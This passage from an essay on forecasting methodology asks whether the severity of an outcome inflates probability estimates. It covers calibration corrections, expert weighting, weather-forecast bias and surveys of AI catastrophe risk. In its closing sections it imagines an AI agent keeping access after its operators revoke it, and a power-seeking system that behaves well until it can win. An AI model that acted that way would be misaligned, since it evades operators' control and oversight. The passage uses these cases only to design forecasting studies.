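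An exceedance curve gives that probability for a series of levels. Suppose four people forecast how many deaths flooding will cause in a region next year, and one of them, Ana, gives the answers the evidence supports.

| Flooding kills at least | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 10 people | 15% | 15% | 22.5% | 18% |
| 100 people | 5% | 5% | 7.5% | 9% |
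| 1,000 people | 1.5% | 8% | 2.25% | 5% |

The figures must not rise as the harm increases, because flooding that kills at least 1,000 people also kills at least 100. Ben's figures do rise, which implies a −3% chance of a death toll between 100 and 999, so he has to change at least one of them. A forecaster who answered only the last question would not have discovered the mistake.

Cara has multiplied all of Ana's figures by 1.5, and her curve falls as it should. Deadly floods are common enough that checking her 60% against past records might still expose the error. Dev agrees with Ana about the mildest case and inflates his figures more as the death toll grows, which is what a severity effect would look like. His curve also falls at every step, and his errors are harder to catch because the largest ones are where there are the fewest records.

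In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. These answers can be turned into exceedance curves. If someone gave 30, 25, 25, 14 and 6 points, their probability of at least severe harm would be 14 + 6, or 20%, and of at least substantial harm, 45%.

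Dividing points guarantees a curve that never rises, so nobody can make Ben's mistake. But it also makes a confused forecaster's answers look as orderly as anyone else's, which removes a warning sign. Asking about each level separately takes longer but keeps that warning sign.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if current practices continued. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. "Catastrophe" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

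Those thresholds are far from equal, so the answers are hard to interpret. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, it will cost $2.5 trillion over five years, and AI would need to cause only 4% of that to pass $100 billion. An expert could give a high probability of catastrophe from cyberattacks while expecting hardly any deaths. A separate curve for each kind of harm would show which one the expert had in mind.

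The financial scale also has a gap between severe losses ($100 million to $10 billion) and catastrophic ones ($100 billion or more), so a $50 billion loss fits neither category. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year.

Gaps matter even more near extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about the death of at least a tenth of humanity and about extinction, which it defined as a population below 5,000, with nothing in between. In the same comment on the plan by Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, Grilo also proposed adding intermediate levels. He suspected that many forecasters who thought they were estimating extinction were picturing the loss of 99% to 99.99% of people. Out of eight billion, that would leave between 80 million and 800,000 survivors,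 at least 160 times the 5,000 threshold. A forecaster who first had to give a probability for each intermediate level would then have to decide how much less likely extinction was.

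## Calibration on comparable questions that resolve

If people overestimate the probability of severe outcomes by a fairly steady amount, an analyst can measure the error on questions that have resolved and remove it from forecasts on questions that haven't. For example, an analyst who asks engineers how likely a dam is to fail could compare their past forecasts of landslides, bridge closures and pump failures with what happened, then correct their answers about the dam or give more weight to the engineers with the best records.

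This method can also correct errors unrelated to severity, and it works without a mild version of the target question. But it requires many known outcomes, and it assumes that people make the same errors about the target question as about the others.

### A correction with a severity term

A common correction is a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds of the event = a + b × (log-odds of the forecast) + c × S

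S is 1 if the outcome is severe and 0 if it is mild. The number a raises or lowers every forecast, b moves forecasts away from 50% or towards it, and c is the extra correction for severe outcomes. Forecasts that need no correction have a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The analyst fits the three numbers by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the known outcomes most probable.

Suppose the fit gives a = 0, b = 1 and c = −0.7, and a forecaster puts the chance of a severe event at 10%. The calculation is:

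- log-odds of the forecast: ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20
- after the correction: −2.20 − 0.7 = −2.90
- corrected odds: e^(−2.90) = 0.055
- corrected probability: 0.055/1.055 = 5.2%

A stated 10% for a mild event would stay at 10%. The −0.7 is invented, but it is about twice the log-odds gap between the two versions of the counter game with the £5 note.

The resolved questions should include both severe and mild events. If they are all severe, S is always 1, and the data determine only the sum of a and c. That sum is enough to correct another severe forecast of the same kind, but not to tell whether severity caused the error.

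The severe and mild events should also happen at about the same rate. Suppose a forecaster is unaffected by severity but pulls every answer towards 50%, so that an event with a 2% chance (odds of 1 to 49) gets a forecast of 12.5% (odds of 1 to 7). If all the mild events in the set have a 50% chance and all the severe ones have a 2% chance, the forecaster is right about the mild events and much too high about the severe ones. An analyst who assumes that b is 1 will find a severity term of −1.95, which divides the odds by seven. Applying that term to a severe event with a 50% chance would turn a correct forecast of 50% into 12.5%. If the set also included mild events with a 2% chance, the forecaster would give those 12.5% too, and a fit that estimates b would correctly give b = 2 and c = 0.

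Severe events can differ from mild ones in other ways that affect the term. For instance, people work harder to prevent them. If engineers reinforce every dam that receives a high forecast, few of those dams will fail, and the forecasts will look inflated even if they were right when made.

### Rain forecasts

Commercial rain forecasts have sometimes been too high, as asymmetric loss would predict. *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services* (2014) calls this a "wet bias" and explains that people notice when it rains on a day that was supposed to be dry. People complain less about an unexpectedly dry day.

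The best data on the bias come from *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008), which covers 14 months of forecasts for 42 places by The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster and website. When the same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only 5.5% of the time. That gap is too large to be chance. If the true rate had been 20% and the 4,930 such forecasts were independent, the observed rate would have fallen between 18.5% and 21.5% with 99% probability.

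Forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right, so no single shift in log-odds could have corrected every forecast. Correcting 20% to 5.5% means dividing the odds by 4.3, which would also turn an accurate forecast of 60% into 26%. An analyst therefore has to check the correction at probabilities close to the target forecast.

The uneven consequences of errors may not be the whole explanation. The Weather Channel's forecasters edited a description, such as "partly cloudy", and software adjusted the probabilities to match. Bickel and Kim suspect that the software treated every probability below 30% as equally "dry", which would have made low forecasts unreliable whatever the forecasters wanted. Same-day and eight-day-ahead forecasts were both too high by 5.2 percentage points on average, even though people rarely edited the eight-day-ahead ones.

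The difference between seasons comes closer to testing whether severity affects forecasts, because rain was about equally frequent in both halves of the year but probably spoils more plans in the warmer half. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) is a later study that covered 734 weather stations and allows a comparison over time. The table shows The Weather Channel's average forecasts.

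| Period | Forecast for | Season | Average forecast | How often it rained | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–06 | Same day | October–March | 21.0% | 18.1% | +2.9 |
| 2004–06 | Same day | April–September | 26.2% | 17.6% | +8.6 |
| 2004–06 | Next day | October–March | 22.9% | 21.5% | +1.4 |
| 2004–06 | Next day | April–September | 26.2% | 19.8% | +6.4 |
| 2008–10 | Next day | October–March | 24.8% | 21.6% | +3.2 |
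| 2008–10 | Next day | April–September | 22.5% | 21.8% | +0.6 |

In the first period, the forecasts were much too high in the warmer months, as asymmetric loss predicts. Warm-season rain was also harder to forecast, and a less certain forecaster should add a bigger margin. But the pattern reversed in the second period. A rough severity term, calculated from the next-day averages with the warmer months as the severe condition, is −0.28 in the first period and +0.14 in the second. The two studies covered different places, so some of the change may be due to location. Still, measuring the error in 2005 and subtracting 6.4 points from every warm-season forecast in 2009 would have made the forecasts less accurate.

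The second study also found errors in the opposite direction. Forecasts from the US National Weather Service were too low by an average of 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the season and how far ahead the forecast was made. The agency's website didn't display a 0% chance of rain and usually didn't display 10% either, so Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as 0%. A choice about what a website displays can therefore produce an error as large as many severity effects.

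### Weighting experts by their records

The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, leaves experts' answers unchanged and decides how much each expert should count. The experts answer about ten questions from their own field to which the analyst knows the answer or soon will. In one study, for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

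For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, and if the expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall into them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After N questions, the analyst counts the share of true values in each interval, s₁ to s₄, and calculates how far they are from those probabilities:

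I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst finds it by comparing 2 × N × I with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose one of ten true values falls below Ana's 5th percentile, one falls above her 95th, and four fall in each of the two middle intervals. Her I is 0.044 and her statistical accuracy is 0.83. Ben's ranges are too narrow, so three true values fall below them, three fall above, and two fall in each of the middle intervals. His I is 0.75 and his statistical accuracy is 0.0018.

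The second measure, informativeness, is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. An expert's weight is

weight = statistical accuracy × informativeness,

or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives the group's combined forecast the best score. If Ben is twice as informative as Ana and both are above the cutoff, he still gets less than half of 1% of the total weight. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. In the long run, experts earn the highest expected weight by stating what they believe, so this is a kind of proper scoring rule.

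Early tests of whether performance weights improve predictions on new questions gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found that they beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but not across 40. These tests held back one question at a time, and Cooke objects that this is unfair to performance weights. If an expert did badly on a question, leaving it out raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that same question.

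Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, instead set the weights on 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored better in 42 of them. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur less than once in five million tries.

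The gain came from narrower ranges, not from better calibration. On the held-back questions, statistical accuracy averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where perfect calibration would average 0.5. There is also evidence that performance weights improve the central estimates. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of older studies in which the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one in 74% of held-back predictions.

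Cooke and colleagues also looked at the simplest method, averaging the experts' medians. Its typical error was 1.65 times as large as with performance weights. They call this a 65% reduction in error, but going from 1.65 to 1 is a 39% reduction. Most of that reduction doesn't require scoring the experts, because combining their whole distributions with equal weights reduced the error by about 32%. The researchers don't seem to have held back any questions for testing, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of performance weights.

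The classical model can do little to correct a severity effect that all the experts share, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest answers. If three experts would put the chance of a deadly flood at 5% but dread raises their answers to 9%, 10% and 12%, no set of weights can bring the result below 9%. Weighting helps only if some experts are less affected than others and the resolved questions reveal which ones. Questions about ground beef would show which experts understand food safety, but probably not whose estimates for a pandemic are less affected by its severity.

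### How many questions it takes

Rare events provide little information about calibration. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether events that forecasters put at 1% really happen 2% of the time. With a 5% chance of a false alarm (one-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent questions required is about

[(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 790.

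Even with 790 questions, the analyst would have to distinguish about eight events from about 16. A severity effect usually raises forecasts, so the more relevant case is a stated 2% when the true probability is 1%, which takes about 990 questions to detect. Distinguishing 10% from 20% takes only about 70.

Estimating a severity term takes more questions because it compares two groups. To detect the term of −0.7 at a stated probability of 10%, an analyst would need about 380 severe questions and 380 mild ones. At a stated probability of 1%, the analyst would need about 3,700 of each. Few organisations could find that many severe events to ask about, and they would also have to wait for all the questions to resolve.

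More forecasters can't make up for too few questions. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015) analysed 764,448 forecasts by 1,718 people, but on only 288 questions. A large crowd gives a precise measure of what people say about each event, but each event still has only one outcome. The questions must also be independent. Asking whether a new virus will reach each of 800 towns produces 800 outcomes, but nearly all of them depend on whether there is a pandemic.

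The classical model works with about ten questions because it asks about quantities. *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) explains that a version for yes-or-no events, in which experts sort events into probability bands, needs far more. As a rule of thumb, the number of questions in a band times the band's probability should be at least four, so a band at 1% needs at least 400 questions.

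Hanea and Nane propose a score that works with fewer questions. It compares the total number of events that happened with the total that the expert's forecasts imply, so opposite errors cancel. An expert who gives ten events a 95% chance and another ten a 5% chance implies a total of ten. If none of the first ten happens and all of the second ten do, the total is still ten, and the expert gets the highest possible score. Someone who overestimated the probability of severe events and underestimated that of mild ones could likewise appear perfectly calibrated, so a test for the effect of severity has to score the two groups separately.

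### Results from the 2022 tournament

In September 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute published a report on the accuracy of the tournament's short-range forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the findings.

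The biggest surprise was how fast AI progressed. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and language models did better than expected on three standard sets of test problems. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each of these outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
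| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Each of the four outcomes favours the experts' forecasts by between two and four to one. Together they would favour those forecasts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they all depended on how fast AI improved, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence.

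The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. A general expectation of rapid technological change would explain why the experts were closer on AI and further off on climate. None of these outcomes is a disaster, so they can't show whether severity affected either group's forecasts.

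The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Over a short period, a forecaster who always gives a rare disaster a 0% chance will usually score better than one who correctly gives it 1%.

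Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. This is a large gain, but taking the median would not remove a severity effect that most of the forecasts shared.

The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would help to settle the disagreement about long-range risks. If the most accurate people had consistently given low estimates, that would have been some reason to trust the superforecasters' figures for extinction over the experts' higher ones. But the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill may still matter in judging such risks, because thirty-eight questions, many of them related, measure a person's skill only roughly, which weakens any correlation. More questions will resolve in 2030, including some about pandemics and the use of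 nuclear weapons.

### Whether accuracy carries over

Forecasting skill carries over to new questions of a similar kind. In the tournaments that Friedman and colleagues studied, the organisers picked out the top 2% of forecasters after the first year, and this group continued to outperform the rest in later years. But the later questions were also about matters such as elections, economic growth and weapons tests. The evidence for the classical model has a similar limit. It comes from tests on other questions with known answers, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if experts' scores depend on something peculiar to those questions, the results may not extend to the unknown quantities that the study is meant to estimate.

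People may also forecast differently when they don't expect anyone to check. In their analysis of the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants searched more freely for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback fell. If so, a severity term measured on questions that resolve next month will be too small for a question about 2100. Mixing near-term and long-term questions without telling forecasters which ones will count towards their score is a partial remedy, but forecasters will still know that a question about 2100 won't resolve soon.

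The analyst must also extrapolate from the disasters in the data to much worse ones. Suppose the resolved questions cover events that kill between ten and 1,000 people, and the severity term falls by 0.2 with each tenfold increase in deaths, starting from zero at ten deaths. If it keeps falling at that rate up to eight billion deaths, it reaches about −1.8, and a stated 10% chance of extinction becomes 1.8%. If it stops falling at 1,000 deaths, which fits the data equally well, it stays at −0.4, and the corrected figure is 6.9%.

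For an unprecedented event, the choice of comparable cases can matter far more than the correction. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used analogues for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses human ability to estimate the chance that it would cause human extinction. The table gives the weighted average for each analogue over fifty years.

| Analogue | What the figure measures | Average |
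|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species driven to extinction | 6.69% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Estimated chance of human extinction | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | Estimated chance of killing everyone | 0.072% |
| Asteroids, supernovas and other proposed threats | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0.0054% |

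The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. A severity term of −0.7 changes a forecast by a factor of two at most, so it would make little difference to a disagreement about which row to use.

The estimate also depends on how the analyst summarises an analogue. For the arrival of an intelligent species, switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean reduces the figure from 6.69% to 0.52%. No earlier invention has caused extinction, so the estimate from that analogue depends on how many inventions the analyst counts. Under Freitas-Groff's starting assumption, zero extinctions in n cases gives an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1), which is 0.6% if we count 81 threatening inventions and 6.3% if we group the same inventions into seven categories.

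Freitas-Groff concludes that reasonable ways of combining the analogues put the chance of extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, but still thinks the exercise is useful because it shows which comparisons a high or low estimate relies on. Someone who gives a high figure, for instance, is probably relying on what humans have done to other animals. That is a fair defence, but the choice of analogue gives severity another way to influence the forecast, since a frightened forecaster may find the most frightening comparison the most convincing. Forecasters could limit this by choosing the analogues and their weights before anyone calculates the frequencies, though they will often be able to guess which analogues will give high numbers.

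## Questions about AI catastrophe

Most well-known probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from surveys that asked for a percentage. None of the surveys below used a matched pair, and nobody could collect payment for correctly forecasting extinction, so the surveys' figures may contain a severity effect of unknown size. This effect is hard to measure because the questions usually define the event by how bad it is.

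### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 15% of those contacted took part. Participants were rewarded with $50 or a donation to charity, regardless of their answers.

In one question, respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, assuming that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also saw one of three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

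| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad (one of five options) | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. Yet its mean was 3.2 points higher, which chance would not readily explain, and the same pattern appeared in the 2022 survey. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Some people may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans did lose control. Severity doesn't explain the difference, because the outcome was equally bad in both questions, but the difference is about as large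 as the gaps between poisonous and sour apples in the orchard.

The five-option question produced a much lower mean than the direct questions, although "extremely bad" should include extinction. Part of the difference could be real, since an AI disaster might happen before machines can do every task. The format probably matters too, because people who must divide 100% among five outcomes have to leave some for the other four. The medians hardly differ, so the difference in means comes mainly from people who gave high answers.

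The survey also asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, and 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could choose such a rating because they considered a scenario likely, disastrous or both. A concern rating therefore can't replace separate questions about likelihood and badness.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused the first direct question with an audience at Harvard, adding the word "unimpeded" and giving ranges to choose from. The audience's median before the event fell in the 40–60% range. We can't tell why this was higher than the researchers' 5%, because the audience had chosen to attend and the wording, format and date had all changed.

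### Surveys in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25%, the mean was 34% and the range was 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI. The organisers did not ask a matching question about a milder outcome, and they did not report paying attendees for accuracy. People who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to attend such a summit, so the high median doesn't show that attendees are more prone to a severity effect.

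The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) used more of the designs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, but does not describe a payment rule. Experts estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered for a world where AI remains an assistant to human workers and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

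| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For a milder outcome, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, the median probabilities were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. This question and the one about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity aren't a matched pair, because any such catastrophe also kills at least 50 people and so must be less likely. The same problem applies to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and of AI-caused extinction at 0.0001%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Logic requires a lower probability for the worse event, so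 the lower estimates don't rule out that severity inflated them.

Some of LEAP's comparisons are less sensitive to dread than its individual figures. Assuming rapid AI progress, experts gave a median probability of 10% to an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15% to a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. If dread had doubled both figures, AI's share of the risk would still be about two thirds. The comparison between slow and rapid progress also holds if dread inflates both answers by the same factor.

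Saeri and colleagues had experts divide 100 points among levels of harm twice, once assuming current practice and once assuming cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. On average, the experts gave a catastrophe from AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals that people didn't intend) a probability of about 17% under current practice and 9% with those efforts. Saeri and colleagues caution that these averages describe what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

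### When the event includes the badness

In the orchard story, the event was picking a bad apple, and the apple could be deadly or merely sour without changing that event. In a question about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the severity is part of the event. Removing it makes a different event, which may have a different probability.

The wording also makes respondents judge how bad an outcome is before they can judge how likely it is. Suppose people hand most decisions to AI systems that carry out their wishes well. Whether respondents count this as disempowerment may depend on whether they like it, so two people who expect the same future could give different probabilities. In comments from the summit's attendees, one would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence, while another thought permanent disempowerment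 was fairly likely but not necessarily bad.

The mild twin of a catastrophe has to be a less harmful event that could happen in the same way. In many AI catastrophe scenarios, an AI system keeps its access to computers after its operators try to revoke that access. The system could then shut down a power grid or rename some old photographs. A question about whether a system keeps its access can therefore have severe and mild versions, though a question about extinction can't.

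### Who gains from a high or low number

Published probabilities of AI catastrophe are now part of a political argument. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, his statement came weeks before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion, and many people took it for a communications blunder or marketing. Meanwhile, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging a briefing for senators.

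People can have reasons to give a high probability of catastrophe, such as winning support for a ban, attracting attention or making a product sound powerful, and reasons to give a low one, such as resisting regulation, reassuring investors or avoiding looking foolish. The same company may have reasons to do both. These incentives don't show that Hubinger's estimate was insincere, and Axios points out that prominent researchers had given similar figures for years.

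People can also have a reason to keep their estimate of extinction risk low, or never to form one, even if nobody else will see it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes having avoided the subject for fear of the moral responsibilities it might bring. Someone who came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years might feel obliged to do something about it.

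Experts can also have a similar stake in survey results. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study by Saeri and colleagues, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. An expert who wants new rules therefore has a reason to estimate the chance at more than 10% under current practice and less than 10% with mitigation. Anonymity protected the experts' reputations but didn't remove any interest they had in the published average. There is no evidence that they answered strategically, but the study had no way to detect it.

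Gold (2026), criticizing Hubinger's figure in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a percentage implies expertise, although no field has a record of predicting AI-caused extinction. That is a good reason to publish how people arrived at a number, but replacing the number with "a serious risk" would leave readers to guess the probability. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is already rather vague, since it fits a belief of 11% or 90%. A figure's deadline can also change when people repeat it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but then describes the figure as the chance of destruction by 2030.

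Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, finds the Automatic AI Risks Outlook more promising. In it, AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI-caused disasters of different sizes. The smallest cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people, and the largest kill 10% of the world's population. The smaller disasters are easier to observe, and we may learn something about the larger ones from them. The forecasters estimated the chance of the largest at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. AI forecasters have no savings or careers to protect, but they may have learned from human writing to let an outcome's severity affect how likely they judge it to be.

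### A combined design

The following design applies several of the methods to one question. If a company revokes an AI agent's access to company records, what is the chance that the agent still has access 24 hours later? The numbers in this example are invented.

The agent deletes out-of-date records for a group of hospitals. In the deadly version, the records are patients' drug doses, and an agent that kept its access would continue deleting them and cause thousands of fatal overdoses. In the harmless version, the records are old canteen menus. A lottery decided which records the agent would handle. The records are in code, so neither the agent nor the security staff knows what they contain. Forecasters in both groups read the same activity logs and learn that the hospitals will use their estimates to decide whether to buy better monitoring.

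The questions break the event into three steps, worded identically in both versions:

1. What is the chance that the agent has a second password its operators don't know about?
2. If it does, what is the chance that it uses that password after the first one stops working?
3. If it uses the password, what is the chance that nobody cuts it off within 24 hours?

A fourth question asks for the overall chance, in case the agent could keep its access in some other way.

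The researchers randomly divide 600 forecasters into four groups of 150. Two groups read the deadly version and two read the harmless one. Within each version, one group answers in percentages and the other says how many times out of 1,000 each step would happen. Testing both formats is useful because the format can greatly affect the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability of human-level AI by fixed dates, the combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years, compared with 17 years when they asked for the date at which fixed probabilities would be reached.

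Suppose the typical answers are:

| Version | Format | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Percentage | 40% | 50% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Deadly | Percentage | 48% | 58% | 38% | 10.6% |
| Harmless | Out of 1,000 | 360 | 460 | 260 | 4.3% |
| Deadly | Out of 1,000 | 440 | 540 | 330 | 7.8% |

The deadly version raises the odds of the whole event by a factor of about 1.9 in both formats. Nothing in the evidence justifies this increase, so it is a severity effect. Answers are also higher when given as percentages than as counts, but this happens for canteen menus as well as drug doses, so it is a format effect.

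Forecasters then rate, from 0 to 10, how bad it would be if the agent kept its access. Suppose the average is 9.5 for the deadly version and 1.2 for the harmless one. These ratings would confirm that the first group saw its outcome as much worse than the second group did.

Finally, the researchers build 40 similar set-ups on isolated servers and run each one 100 times. Before seeing the results, forecasters estimate how often the agent will keep its access. Each forecaster keeps the story they started with, so the same set-up is deadly for some and harmless for others. The runs take only days, so the researchers can pay forecasters for accuracy. Suppose that, where the agent keeps access 5% of the time, people answering in percentages typically say 6% in the harmless version and 10% in the deadly one. Correcting the odds of the original answers by the same factors changes 6.0% to 5.0% in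 the harmless version and 10.6% to 5.3% in the deadly one. The corrected answers are nearly equal and, judging by the test results, roughly right.

Other results would mean different things:

| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Deadly answers are higher only in percentages | The effect of severity depends on the format |
| The two versions match, but both are well above the test results | People overestimate this event for reasons unrelated to severity |
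| The averages match, but deadly answers vary more | Severity raises some people's answers and lowers others' |
| Deadly answers are lower | People are being hopeful, or want to avoid causing alarm |

The third pattern is worth looking for because people have reasons both to exaggerate AI risk and to play it down. To test whether policy stakes are responsible, the researchers could tell half of each group that legislators will see the results and the other half that only the research team will. If the gap between versions appeared only among people told that legislators would see the results, they would probably be changing their reports rather than their beliefs. Reciprocal scoring against the harmless group could then give the deadly group a reason not to exaggerate.

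Finding enough experts would be hard. If answers varied as much as they did in the counter game, 300 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5.5 points on a single step. LEAP has over 330 experts, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A study that split them between two versions could reliably detect only gaps of about 7.5 points or more.

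To estimate the risk of a catastrophe, forecasters would also have to estimate the chance that an agent with unauthorised access goes on to kill a tenth of humanity, and this fourth step has no harmless version. If dread made forecasters say 1 in 1,000 when the evidence supported 1 in 10,000, the final estimate would be ten times too high even after a perfect correction of the first three steps.

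### Real differences in likelihood

A forecaster may be right to give different probabilities to a harmless AI incident and a catastrophe. A system able to kill a tenth of humanity would probably also be better at hiding a password. Operators may guard dangerous systems more carefully. A power-seeking system might behave well when little was at stake and resist only when it expected to win. Some of LEAP's forecasters also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

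This is a serious objection to comparing everyday AI failures with an AI takeover, but the hospital design largely avoids it. The agent is equally capable in both versions, and neither it nor the security staff know what the records contain. The contents therefore can't affect how hard the agent tries to keep its access or how closely anyone watches it. Forecasters who still give the deadly version a higher probability can't justify this by differences in capability, effort or monitoring.

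The researchers could also measure how much capability matters by adding a more capable agent. Suppose forecasters give a 6% chance that the ordinary agent keeps access to the menus, 15% for the capable agent with the menus, and 18% for the capable agent with the drug doses. In log-odds, about four fifths of the rise from 6% to 18% comes from capability, which may be a good reason for a higher estimate. The remaining rise, from 15% to 18%, is the severity effect.

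This control makes the experiment test a much narrower question than the one people care about. Applying its correction to an estimate of the probability of extinction assumes that severity affects both answers in the same way. That assumption is hardest to defend for a system that behaves well until it can win, because its behaviour depends on what is at stake, and the hospital design works by hiding the stakes from the agent.
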